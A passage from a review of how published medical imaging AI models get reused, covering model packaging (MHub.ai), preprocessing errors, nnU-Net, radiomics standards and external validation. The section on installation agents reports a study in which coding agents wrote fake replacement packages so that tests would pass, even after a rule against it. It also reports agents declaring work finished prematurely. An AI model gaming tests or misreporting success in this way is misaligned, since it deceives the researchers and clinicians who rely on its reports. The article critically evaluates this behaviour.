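Containers also don't include the graphics driver, which stays on the host computer. Installing Docker requires administrator rights, which a hospital's IT department may refuse. An alternative called Singularity gives the software inside a container only the rights of the person who runs it, and it can convert most Docker containers. A container that downloads its weights at run time must do so at every start, because each run begins from the same frozen copy. Results can also vary between computers. Matelsky and colleagues cite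 studies in which a popular program for brain MRI produced significantly different outlines on different operating systems, probably because tiny numerical differences had grown during processing. They think most users can ignore this, but they advise checking results whether or not a container is used.

### From ModelHub.AI to MHub.ai

A container makes a model easier to install but not easier to operate, because each container may require scans in a different format or folder and produce different outputs. Hosny and colleagues tried to solve this in 2019 with ModelHub.AI, which combined a container with an engine that loads the input and passes it through the model. Contributors added their weights and model-specific code to a template, and users could then run every model through the same interface.

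The collection held 20 models, including six for medical scans and nine for classifying everyday photographs. Hosny and colleagues ran the nine photograph models on 50,000 images and described the accuracies as comparable to the published ones. Eight of the nine had a published figure for how often the top prediction was right, and seven of those eight scored 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points lower in packaged form. Small differences in how the packaged versions prepared the photographs could explain this. The gaps are minor, but a user who only checked that the models ran would not have noticed them.

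*On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* (Meine, Mou and colleagues, 2025) describes MHub.ai as the same project under a new name, now limited to medical imaging. Nürnberg and colleagues packaged 30 models for it, including 20 that outline structures and eight that make predictions. All 30 were open-source and had peer-reviewed papers, but only 12 originally came with complete instructions. Nine had brief or incomplete instructions, and nine had none.

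Each MHub.ai container holds the model's weights as well as the software, so it downloads nothing at run time. The command to run a model is the same except for the model's name, and the user supplies one folder of DICOM scans and another for the results. Inside the container, a chain of small programs sorts the files into separate scans, converts them to the format the model needs, runs the model and converts the resulting outline back to DICOM. Before they were packaged, 20 of the 30 models could not read DICOM.

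Every model also has a standard metadata file that records the type of scan the model accepts, the maximum recommended slice thickness, the training data, the licence, and any known limitations. Software can search these files, so a user can look for, say, every model that outlines the left upper lobe of the lung on CT.

The last component is a stored test case, which consists of a sample scan and the output the packaged model produced for it. A test program runs the model on the scan again and compares the new output with the old. It flags any structure whose Dice score falls below 0.99. For a model that returns numbers, the program reports any value that differs. Nürnberg and colleagues keep updating their platform and rebuilding the containers, so they repeat the test before each rebuild to catch any change in output caused by a new library version.

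The test detects even small changes in a model's output but doesn't measure accuracy, because the reference is the model's own earlier output. A model that missed small tumours in the reference output will pass if it misses them again. One sample scan also can't reveal a fault that appears only on unusual anatomy or with a rare scanner setting. Still, if more developers published such a case, users like the students in Munich could at least tell a broken installation from a poor model.

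To demonstrate the platform, Nürnberg and colleagues compared three lung models (TotalSegmentator, LungMask and LungLobes) on a public collection of 422 chest CTs from patients with lung cancer. Running the models took only three nearly identical commands. The researchers scored the results for 303 patients, leaving out 113 whose lungs the experts had outlined as one region and six whose outlines didn't line up with the scans. All three models reached high Dice scores. The clearest difference was that LungLobes scored about 0.01 lower on the left lung than on the right, which could simply reflect the left lung's smaller size.

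The comparison shows that the platform works, and doing it by hand would have been tedious. But the team that built the platform ran the comparison, using models it had packaged itself, so the result doesn't show how much time an outside hospital would save. Lung outlining is also one of the easier tasks in the field. A harder test would be to give staff at several hospitals the same models in original and packaged form, and record how many of them got the correct output and how long they took.

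Somebody also has to package the model, write the metadata, find a suitable public scan and pass the tests. Nürnberg and colleagues supply 18 reusable components to reduce the work, and their tutorial on packaging a practice model takes 90 minutes. A real model, with its own dependencies and perhaps no instructions, probably takes longer. Developers who didn't have time to write a README are unlikely to volunteer, so much of the work falls to the platform's own staff.

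### Has packaging increased reuse?

No platform appears to have shown that packaging models has led to more reuse. Hosny and colleagues counted the models in their collection and measured accuracy, and Nürnberg and colleagues did much the same seven years later. Neither paper reports how many outsiders ran the packaged models or published work with them.

Most of these collections are also small. ModelHub.AI had six models for medical scans in 2019, and MHub.ai had 30 in early 2026. Meine and colleagues counted 39 public models in the MONAI Model Zoo, a specialised medical collection with its own packaging format. Hugging Face, a general website for sharing AI models, is far larger, but it lets people upload models without any description, and some don't work as supplied. So far, no platform seems to have both strict requirements and a large number of models.

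Packaging standards can also fail because few people adopt them. Meine and colleagues recall that DICOM once included a feature called Hosted Applications for plugging outside algorithms into hospital software. DICOM's maintainers later deprecated it, partly because of low adoption and partly because a single interface was too hard to maintain across so many clinical systems.

TotalSegmentator is the best counterexample, because outside projects do use it. Nürnberg and colleagues note its simple installation and consistent commands. Its developers made it simple to install without using a shared platform. These features probably encouraged its use, but it also segments 104 structures, which makes it useful to researchers with very different questions. A model that installs just as easily but grades one rare tumour would have far fewer potential users.

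Download figures for packaged models wouldn't show whether packaging increases use, because platforms tend to choose models that are already good and well known. A better study would package a random half of comparable released models and count how many outside groups had used each model two or three years later. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that packaging saves time for people who already want a model, but there is much less reason to believe that it attracts many new users.

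### AI agents that install models

Packaging by hand may soon matter less, because AI agents can now do much of the installation. An agent here is a language model that can type commands, read the error messages and try again. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 51 research projects from computing and the sciences. For each project, the agent received the paper, the code and a bare cloud computer without a graphics driver, and had 10 to 60 minutes to get the software ready for one of the paper's experiments. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the projects, and the worst on 7.8%. On the 25 AI projects, most of which needed a graphics card, success rates ranged from zero to 52%.

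In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped too early and declared the job finished, often after an easier check than the task required. Confirming that a library loads, for example, doesn't establish that the experiment runs. Age was also a problem, as five of the ten older projects needed repairs to work with modern software, compared with three of the 41 newer ones.

In *MADE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to what a hospital researcher would want, which was to turn each of 122 published models into a service that accepts new input and returns output. Their system, MADE, succeeded with 84 of them (68.9%). Two general-purpose systems, SWE-agent and OpenHands, succeeded with 67 and 30 using the same language model, so the software around the language model makes a large difference. The collection included 27 models that take images, but Liu and colleagues don't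 give separate results for medical ones.

Half of MADE's 38 failures happened because it couldn't find or obtain the weights. Another five came from missing libraries or code modules, four from containers that wouldn't build, and two from graphics card software. The rest concerned the service itself. Liu and colleagues had checked by hand that every model had all the necessary material, so at least some of those weights must have existed when they assembled the collection. MADE may have failed to find them, or the download may have stopped working. Wang and colleagues excluded projects with unavailable weights from the start, so their success rates don't reflect this problem.

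MADE's success rate also doesn't measure accuracy. Liu and colleagues counted an installation as successful if the output had the right structure on five test inputs. A model that received wrongly scaled scans would pass if its output still had that structure.

Other systems convert whole repositories into tools that a chatbot can operate. *Code2MCP* (2025) describes a system that converted 32 of 50 repositories and repaired most initial failures within three rounds of running, reviewing and fixing the code. *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) presents Paper2Agent, which starts from a paper and its code. Paper2Agent took about three hours to turn AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of genetic variants, into 22 tools. The resulting agent correctly answered all 15 questions from the AlphaGenome tutorial and all 15 new ones. Claude Code, a general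 coding agent that worked directly from the repository, answered 9 of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones correctly.

That is impressive, but AlphaGenome was a fairly easy case. It has good documentation, and users reach it with an access key, so Paper2Agent didn't have to find the model's weights or match them to a graphics card. None of the main case studies involved medical images. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't turn incomplete or badly documented code into a reliable tool.

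All of these success rates come from language models that are no longer the best available, so current agents probably do better. If difficult installation is what keeps most published models out of use, reuse should rise noticeably as more people use agents.

Agents may also fake a successful installation, which human installers rarely do. Matter gave two installation systems small software projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. The agents should have reported that installation was impossible, but they usually wrote a fake replacement so that the tests would pass, and the systems mostly recorded a success. In one set of experiments, all 16 runs ended this way. After Matter added an explicit rule against it, 15 of 24 runs still did. When a simpler system built for the study was given both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem,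 the agent cheated in none of 16 runs.

A fake package could be hard to notice in medical imaging. If an agent replaced a missing preprocessing library with its own rough version, the model might still outline a plausible liver in slightly the wrong place. If the agent couldn't find a risk model's weights and used random ones, the model would still return a number between 0 and 1. Checking only the form of the output would miss both errors.

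A stored test case like MHub.ai's would expose many such fakes, as long as the agent can't alter the reference output. A segmentation network with random weights has practically no chance of matching the developers' outline with a Dice score of 0.99. An agent still can't recover weights that nobody released, though it can increasingly work out the library versions by trial and error.

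## Preprocessing and configuration: how the same scan gives different results

A model that reproduces the developers' sample output can still fail on a hospital's own scans. Those scans have to go through the same conversions as the training scans, and most conversion mistakes cause no error message.

### From the archive to the network

The user first has to choose a series. One CT examination in the PACS usually holds several, such as thin and thick slices, a sharp version for the lungs and a smooth one for soft tissue, and perhaps scans before and after an injection of contrast dye. Papers often specify only "chest CT". The program will probably crash if the user picks the flat planning image by mistake. If they pick the smooth series when the developers trained on the sharp one, it will run normally but may perform slightly worse, with no sign of why. *Lessons learned from deploying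 imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at one hospital blamed the wrong series or the wrong side of the body for 19 of their 140 negative ratings.

The next step is to get the right units. A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body weakens X-rays (μ) and compares it with water and air. The result is in Hounsfield units (HU):

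HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) / (μ of water − μ of air)

CT intensities are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1000. DICOM files usually store other whole numbers, with a slope and an intercept in the header for converting them to HU. A stored value of 1064 with slope 1 and intercept −1024 is 1064 × 1 − 1024 = 40 HU, which is typical of soft tissue. Some programs apply this conversion automatically and others return the stored numbers, so it's easy to skip the step or do it twice. Papers rarely mention the conversion because it is obvious to the developers. The error is hard to see because many viewers adjust the brightness automatically and show a normal-looking scan.

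Sometimes the original values no longer exist. *Astra* (2026), which describes a system that drafts reports from CT scans, used some scans that had already been converted from Hounsfield units to brightness levels from 0 to 255. The team estimated from the metadata that −1000 HU corresponded to level 42 and 200 HU to level 246. Each level therefore covers about 6 HU, and smaller differences are permanently lost.

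A faulty conversion between file formats can also mirror a scan. DICOM coordinates increase towards the patient's left and back, while those of NIfTI, a common research format, increase towards the right and front. An upside-down scan usually leads to obviously wrong outlines, but a mirrored one is harder to notice because the lungs still look plausible. The model may outline both lungs well but swap their labels. This doesn't affect the total lung volume, but it is a serious error if a surgeon relies on the labels.

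### Voxel size and brightness

Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, process a scan as a grid of voxels without using the voxels' physical size. That size varies widely between scans. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) uses a public set of 131 liver scans whose slice thickness ranges from 0.70 to 5.0 mm. Developers therefore resample every scan to a common voxel size, but they choose different sizes. The Kaggle prize winners who used cubic voxels chose widths from 0.625 to 2 mm.

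A round lung nodule 6 mm across has a volume of 113 mm³, so it fills about 113 voxels at 1 mm spacing but only 14 at 2 mm. If a network trained on 1 mm voxels receives the 2 mm version, the nodule spans only as many voxels as a 3 mm nodule in the training data, and the network may well miss it. The output then looks the same as it would for a patient with no nodule.

Papers usually give the voxel size but often leave out the interpolation method, which is the rule for calculating new values between the old ones. Smooth interpolation suits the scan itself but is wrong for a map of organ labels, because halfway between organ 1 and organ 3 it produces organ 2. The liver paper specifies smooth (trilinear) interpolation for scans and nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest label, for label maps. Other developers fix the number of voxels and let the voxel size vary. *Parallel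 Training Using a CNN-DNN Architecture* (2026) resizes every CT to 224 × 224 × 64 voxels, so a voxel covers more of a tall patient than of a short one.

Clipping replaces every value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit, and rescaling turns what remains into small numbers that suit the network. The voxel of 40 HU can enter a network as any of these:

| Clipping range (HU) | Rescaling | Value for 40 HU |
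|---|---|---|
| −160 to 240 | To 0–1 | 0.50 |
| −1000 to 400 | To 0–1 | 0.74 |
| −1000 to 200 | To −1–1 | 0.73 |
| −1000 to 1000 | To −1–1 | 0.04 |
| −17 to 201 | Subtract 99.40, divide by 39.39 | −1.51 |

A common range for viewing soft tissue is −160 to 240. *Parallel Training* clips to −1000 to 400, and the liver paper to −17 to 201. *GreenRFM* (2026) uses −1000 to 200 for chest scans and −1000 to 1000 for a set of liver scans, so the right range can depend on the body part even within one project. All these choices are defensible, but scans must be clipped to the same range at inference as in training.

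If the user forgets to apply the intercept, the software reads the voxel as 1064 HU, clips it to 240, and passes it on as 1.00. Almost all the patient's tissue also becomes 1.00. Air, with a stored value of 24, becomes 0.46, close to the correct value for soft tissue.

When a paper omits the intensity range, a user can't fall back on convention. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) notes that ranges vary widely even among papers on liver tumours, and finds that a narrow range suited to the task improves segmentation. Other models need constants from the training data. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) clips scans to −1000 to 1900 HU and rescales them with the mean and standard deviation of its whole pre-training dataset, so a user needs those two numbers to prepare a new scan correctly.

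The order of steps matters too. *Parallel Training* lists rescaling before clipping. If the values are rescaled to 0–1, clipping them to the range −1000 to 400 afterwards would change nothing, because they would all already be within it. The team presumably clipped first, but a reader has to guess.

### Cropping, patches and clean-up

Cropping out the air and the table around the patient saves memory, but it can also change the brightness of everything that remains. MRI has no standard intensity scale like CT's Hounsfield units, so developers usually subtract each scan's own mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the tissue in a brain scan has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, voxels of 80 and 120 enter the network as −1.0 and 1.0 after a tight crop. If half the image is black background, the mean falls to 50 and the standard deviation rises to 52, so the same voxels enter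 as 0.58 and 1.35, less than half as far apart.

*The LUMirage* (2025) found that a leading deep network for aligning brain scans was sensitive to cropping. It points out that such sensitivity shifts the work of preprocessing to users, who may not know what the developers did in training.

Whole CT scans are often too large for a graphics card's memory, so the software divides them into patches, runs the network on each, and joins the results. Networks are less accurate near a patch's edge, so if the patches don't overlap, the outline may have visible straight seams. Patches that are too small cause a less obvious problem, because the network has less of the surrounding anatomy to use. Some software also runs the network on mirrored copies of each patch and averages the answers. Mirroring along three axes gives eight versions to process, so a user may switch this off to save time and get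 a slightly different outline from the published one.

The network usually outputs a probability for each voxel, and a threshold turns these probabilities into an outline. A classification model also needs a threshold, but its AUROC doesn't depend on one, so a paper can report excellent discrimination without specifying which score a hospital should count as positive.

Clean-up often keeps only the largest connected piece of an outline. This removes stray specks from a liver outline, but when the target is tumours, it can delete a real second tumour while making the result look tidier.

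Finally, the software has to map the outline back onto the original scan. A shifted outline is easy to see in a viewer, but not if the model exports only a measurement. At 2 mm spacing, each of the nodule's 14 voxels occupies 8 mm³, for a total of 112 mm³. If a program assumes 1 mm voxels, it reports 14 mm³, an eighth of the true volume, even though the outline is correct.

### How much a mismatch costs

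The clearest recent test is in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), which evaluates five trained versions of a model that measures a fetus's head, using ultrasound images from a cheap handheld probe. When the software stretched each image to fit the network's fixed input shape, the measurements were off by 49.45 mm on average. With the same images and weights, the error fell to 16.59 mm when the software scaled each image evenly and filled the gaps with blank margins, known as letterboxing.

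Stretching made the measurement too small in every case, because it squashed the head along one axis. It also made measurements vary far more between the five versions, with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm compared with 0.57 mm. But even with the best preprocessing method, there was still a 6.9-fold gap between the handheld probe and the hospital device.

A mismatch in resolution can be just as damaging. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) covers 11 tasks with tiny medical images. A network trained on images 64 pixels wide and tested on images enlarged from 28 pixels scored 0.568 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. After the team retrained it on images enlarged in the same way, it scored 0.733. On tissue slides, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.91. Retraining also changed the network's weights, so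 this isn't a pure test of preprocessing. But the second set of training images had less detail than the first, so better data is unlikely to explain the improvement.

*The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for language models that answer questions about medical images. Models performed worse when image resolution differed between training and use than when it was low in both. Training on an even mix of high- and low-resolution images largely solved the problem, so developers can make a model more tolerant of different resolutions if they plan for them.

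Other choices make little difference. *DALE-CT* (2026) compared seven ways of preparing chest CTs for a network with fixed weights. At the same resolution, cropping to the body raised the average precision–recall score only from 0.5382 to 0.5421. However, the network's output went through a small trainable component, which may have adapted to each kind of input. Someone who downloads a finished model and runs it unchanged doesn't get this adaptation.

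Differences of this size can also be noise. *CT-PrepAgent* (2026) compares several automatic ways of preparing CT scans. On one bone dataset, two of them produced identical settings and identical data, but the Dice scores of the resulting models still differed by 0.0080.

The same named setting can give different results in different libraries because they implement it differently. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shrank a special 6 × 6 test image with the nearest-neighbour method in two popular libraries. Pillow returned solid black and OpenCV solid white. The two libraries' results look much the same on ordinary pictures, but the paper warns that the difference can still make a model less stable. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) remarked that few developers described their resizing method, and showed that changing it altered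 a photograph classifier's top five predictions. In hospitals, Kadoury and colleagues saw inconsistent results between PyTorch libraries that processed images differently.

These experiments measure how much a preprocessing mismatch affects a model's performance, not how often outside users cause one. They show that a poor score at another hospital has at least two possible explanations. The model may not suit that hospital's patients and scanners, or somebody may have prepared the scans wrongly. Readers can't tell which explanation is right unless the evaluators describe their preprocessing as fully as the developers should have.

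### nnU-Net: rules in place of trial and error

Developers have traditionally chosen these settings by experience and trial and error. nnU-Net ("no new net") is a free program that works them out from the training data. In *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019) kept a plain U-Net and focused on everything around the network. U-Net is a 2015 design that shrinks an image in stages to capture context, then enlarges it to recover detail.

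The program begins by measuring the training set's image sizes, voxel spacings and brightness values. It then applies fixed rules:

- **Voxel size:** nnU-Net takes the median spacing along each axis. When the slices are much thicker than the pixels are wide, it uses the 10th percentile for slice thickness, so that scans with thin slices lose less detail.
- **CT brightness:** It pools the voxels inside all the labelled structures, clips at their 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Every scan gets the same treatment, because Hounsfield units have a physical meaning. For MRI, it uses each scan's own mean and standard deviation.
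- **Patch size:** It starts with the median size of a scan and reduces it until training fits in the graphics card's memory. If a patch would cover less than an eighth of a typical scan, it also trains a network on a coarser copy to supply the wider view.
- **Inference:** Neighbouring patches overlap by half, and the centre of each counts for more than its edges. The program also averages over mirrored copies.
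- **Clean-up:** It keeps only the largest piece if this raises the average Dice score on held-out training scans without lowering the score for any structure.

The settings depend on one another, so copying just one from another paper can make results worse. For example, a smaller voxel size means the scan contains more voxels, so a patch with the same number of voxels covers less of the body, and the network's architecture has to change as well.

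Isensee and colleagues tested nnU-Net on 49 segmentation tasks, and it set a new best result on 29. They also examined a 2019 kidney tumour competition with more than 100 entrants. The winner used a 3D U-Net with residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers, but other teams with the same basic design finished anywhere from the top of the rankings to the bottom. The choice of network therefore didn't decide the result, although the rankings can't show which setting mattered because the teams differed in many ways at once.

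A competition with a stricter design supports these findings. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams developed a method on seven tasks, then applied it to three unseen tasks without changing the network's design or training settings by hand. nnU-Net came first of 19 teams in both phases. Over the next two years, it won 33 of 53 further tasks, sometimes with minor changes.

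nnU-Net's main benefit for reuse is that it stores its settings with the weights and applies them again at inference, so the user doesn't have to choose a clipping range or voxel size. Problems in the input file can still affect the result. nnU-Net can't detect that someone chose the wrong series or forgot to apply the intercept, and resampling a 5 mm slice to 1 mm adds no detail.

### New architectures against a well-configured baseline

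After nnU-Net, researchers went on publishing new network designs that they reported as better than a U-Net. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, suspected that many had beaten only badly configured baselines. They trained 19 versions of recent methods on six public datasets, all on the same type of graphics card, and rotated which fifth of each dataset they held out for testing. These are the average Dice scores for some of the methods on the two datasets that separated them best:

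| Method | KiTS (kidneys and tumours) | AMOS (abdominal organs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 0.860 | 0.886 |
| Largest updated nnU-Net | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| MedNeXt | 0.883 | 0.896 |
| U-Mamba | 0.862 | 0.891 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| SwinUNETR inside nnU-Net | 0.813 | 0.838 |
| SwinUNETR inside Auto3DSeg | 0.528 | 0.851 |

U-Mamba adds Mamba layers, a recent invention for handling long sequences, to a U-Net. Its original paper didn't test the same network without those layers. When the benchmark team did, the scores barely changed. They attribute the reported improvement to the residual U-Net used with the Mamba layers.

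SwinUNETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The two SwinUNETR rows show the same design in two frameworks that set the configuration differently. Auto3DSeg scored 0.285 lower on kidneys, a difference far larger than the gaps between most of the architectures, and slightly higher on abdominal organs. The comparison is a little unfair to Auto3DSeg because it normally starts SwinUNETR from pretrained weights, and the team turned this off so that every method started from scratch.

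They also tried to improve another Auto3DSeg network by hand, following its official tutorial. On one fifth of the kidney data, its score rose from 0.837 to 0.878, but the final training run took 247 hours of graphics card time. The original nnU-Net took 9 hours and scored 0.863. One intermediate attempt used eight graphics cards and scored only 0.768.

MedNeXt, a convolutional network, was the strongest rival to nnU-Net. Part of its advantage came from using 1 mm cubic voxels on every dataset. On heart MRI, switching an updated nnU-Net from its default spacing to 1 mm cubes raised its score from 0.917 to 0.926, level with MedNeXt. The patch and batch sizes also changed, so spacing may not explain the whole gain. The gain also means that nnU-Net's rules don't always find the best setting.

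nnU-Net's own developers ran this benchmark, and they naturally know how to get the best out of it. Against that, most of the rival methods already ran inside nnU-Net, in their developers' own versions. SwinUNETR was an exception. The team had to fit it into nnU-Net themselves because its instructions for new datasets were incomplete.

All these networks were trained afresh, so the benchmark compares methods rather than released weights. It does suggest why outsiders ignore many published architectures. A hospital researcher who wants to outline kidneys has little reason to install one if a free program does as well or better without manual tuning.

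### Radiomics: agreement on the arithmetic

The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) set out to make different radiomics programs compute the same feature values. In *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*, Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues (2020) report how 25 teams, each with its own software, tried to standardise 174 common features.

The teams began with an artificial image of 80 voxels and no preprocessing, so only the arithmetic could differ. In the first round, fewer than three teams agreed on the most common answer for 232 of 302 computed values (76.8%), perhaps partly because few teams had programmed some of the features yet. The organisers sent round the results about every four weeks, and the teams corrected their software and the definitions. By March 2019, two and a half years later, agreement was still that weak for only 2 of 487 values.

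The teams did the same with a CT scan of a lung cancer patient, using five prescribed configurations. They standardised 169 of the 174 features. Nine teams then computed features for 51 patients with soft-tissue cancers, and 166 of the 169 features had excellent agreement on CT. Anyone who writes radiomics software can now check it against the reference values. The project's manual, *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), gives each definition a permanent four-character code, which researchers can cite to show which version of a feature they used.

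The first round left out image filters, which many radiomics formulas need, including the one for bile duct inflammation. Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2024), in *The image biomarker standardization initiative*, standardised eight types of filter, including wavelets. They couldn't standardise Riesz transformations, another family of filters, partly because too few teams submitted values. In the final test, 458 of 486 filtered features had good or excellent agreement. Even people who wrote the software sometimes set it up wrongly, and the organisers had told teams about obvious configuration errors along the way.

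IBSI didn't specify which configuration a study should use. *The ImSURE phantoms*, a paper on a set of artificial test images, describes how the five configurations differ, including whether the software works slice by slice or in 3D and how it groups brightness values into bins. Suppose a tumour's voxels range from −50 to 150 HU. Bins 25 HU wide divide them into 8 groups, while fixing the number of bins at 32 makes each about 6 HU wide. A feature that counts how often neighbouring voxels fall into the same bin will have very different values under the two methods. Both follow the standard, so writing "IBSI-compliant software" in a methods section doesn't give readers enough information to repeat the calculation.

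The standard also doesn't control anything that happens before the software opens the scan. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a review, lists scanner settings, image reconstruction and how someone drew the outline among the things that still change feature values. Even a feature that every program computes identically may be useless for prediction. Whybra and colleagues attribute the small number of radiomics tools in clinics to poor clinical evidence as well as the lack of standards, and standard software can fix only the lack of standards.

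### What a complete specification would contain

Most of what an outsider needs would fit on one page:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Series | Scan type, contrast, reconstruction, permitted slice thickness, and how to choose among several series |
| Values | Expected units, and which program converts the stored numbers |
| Orientation | Order and direction of the axes |
| Resampling | Voxel or grid size, interpolation for scans and for labels, library and version |
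| Brightness | Clipping limits, rescaling formula with its constants, and the order of the two |
| Cropping | The rule, and whether it comes before or after rescaling |
| Inference | Patch size, overlap, weighting, mirroring, and number of networks averaged |
| Output | Threshold, clean-up, and the meaning of each label |
| Mapping back | Interpolation, file format, and units of any measurement |
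| Radiomics only | 2D or 3D calculation, bins, filter settings, and software version |

Some teams already do part of this. The liver paper reports its clipping limits, mean and standard deviation, and the code released with it includes a file containing these values. Nürnberg and colleagues require a record of whether the training scans used contrast.

The list should accompany the preprocessing code, which Colliot and colleagues consider necessary for exact reproduction because preprocessing often strongly influences the results.

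A sample scan with its final output can reveal that something went wrong, but not at which step. Developers could make the fault much easier to find by also publishing the voxel values that enter the network. Users could then prepare the same scan and compare their values with the published ones, voxel by voxel. Whybra and colleagues checked filtered images in much this way, and counted two images as matching if every voxel differed by less than 1% of the brightness range. With the soft-tissue clipping above, a forgotten intercept would show up as 1.00 where the developers had 0.50. A hospital would still have to check a few of its own scans, because its scanners may store values with a different slope and intercept than the sample's.

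## Accuracy on images from other hospitals

A hospital can prepare its scans correctly and still get worse results than the paper reported. To rule out a fault in the hospital's setup, staff can first run the model on public images that already have a published score. *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography* made this check when it tested the publicly available mammography models. The models' predictions agreed with earlier published results, so the downloads were complete and the installation worked.

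The team then ran the models on all of CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms. The AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.85 in earlier work on a selected part of the collection. Neither a broken installation nor a move to another hospital can explain that fall. The selected images were probably easier. The team also suggests that CBIS-DDSM may be a harder test because its images vary much more in size and brightness than those in INbreast, another public collection. Matching the published score on public images doesn't rule out a preprocessing error on a hospital's own scans. If the values that enter the network are also correct for those scans and accuracy is still lower, the model really is less accurate on them.

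### Why accuracy falls

Hospitals take images differently. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. In the NIH test set, 38% of the X-rays were front-to-back views, which staff usually take when a patient can't stand. Front-to-back views made up 84% of the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view and none of the Hanoi X-rays. The same heart looks larger in this view because it lies further from the detector.

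The patients differ as well, including those who don't have the disease. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested this with four models that match X-rays to written descriptions. They compared 200 X-rays labelled as tuberculosis first with 800 from healthy people, then with 800 from people who had other illnesses. The AUROC was lower in the second comparison by between 0.075 and 0.306, although the models, the tuberculosis images and the share of tuberculosis cases stayed the same. On a Vietnamese dataset, the three medical models among the four did worse than guessing (an AUROC below 0.5) at telling tuberculosis from pneumonia or a lung tumour. A paper that uses healthy people for comparison therefore reports results on an easier task than the one in a chest clinic.

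Age can have a similar effect. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, cites a fracture model trained on younger patients. When researchers applied it to older patients, its specificity (the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly clears) fell sharply.

The way images are labelled can raise or lower a model's measured accuracy. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.893 in Hanoi and 0.829 at the training hospital (NIH) for the same ten findings. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Some of the network's apparent errors on the NIH images were probably correct answers scored against wrong labels.

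The last cause, shortcut learning, is the most troublesome because it can make a model look excellent at the hospital where it was trained. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network can score well there by recognising portable images, but that cue is useless at a hospital that uses portable machines for every patient. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model for breast screening in Newfoundland and Labrador by adding cancer cases from two other collections to its training data. The added cases made the model worse on the local test set, and traces of each image's origin remained after the team normalised the images. If all the added images show cancer, a network can learn to predict cancer from an image's origin, which doesn't help it find tumours in local images.

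Developers often supply a heatmap of the regions that influenced a prediction, hoping doctors will notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. Chapagai and colleagues found this a poor safeguard. On the Stanford images, the hottest point of the convolutional network's heatmap fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings. When other radiologists marked a point, it fell inside the area for 88.8%. Heatmaps for false alarms usually looked as anatomically plausible as those for correct findings. The network's confidence was a more useful guide to errors, but only a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of its positive calls were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half of those calls reduced this to 42.1%.

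### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

A model's positive results become less trustworthy when fewer patients are ill, even if the model doesn't change. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of ill patients, and a specificity of 90%.

| Among 1,000 patients | 50% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 450 of 500 | 9 of 10 |
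| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 500 | 99 of 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

In general, with prevalence p:

share of positives that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can be the same in both columns. The right-hand column is the realistic one for breast screening, where about 1% of women are expected to have cancer, according to *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. Test sets often have a much higher proportion of cancers, because researchers would otherwise need a huge number of images to include enough of them. At 1% prevalence, this model would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its positive results to be right.

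Hospital staff may see this as a loss of accuracy, even though the model's accuracy has not fallen. If they read "90% accurate" and then find that eleven of every twelve alarms are false, they will probably stop looking at the alarms.

### How large the falls are

The most useful count comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They collected 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that had tested 86 deep learning algorithms on both internal and external data. Of these algorithms, 70 (81%) did at least slightly worse on the external data. The fall was 0.05 or more for 42 of them (49%), on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.10 or more for 21 (24%), which the review calls substantial. Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full distribution as percentages, which correspond to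 these counts:

| Change in AUROC on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
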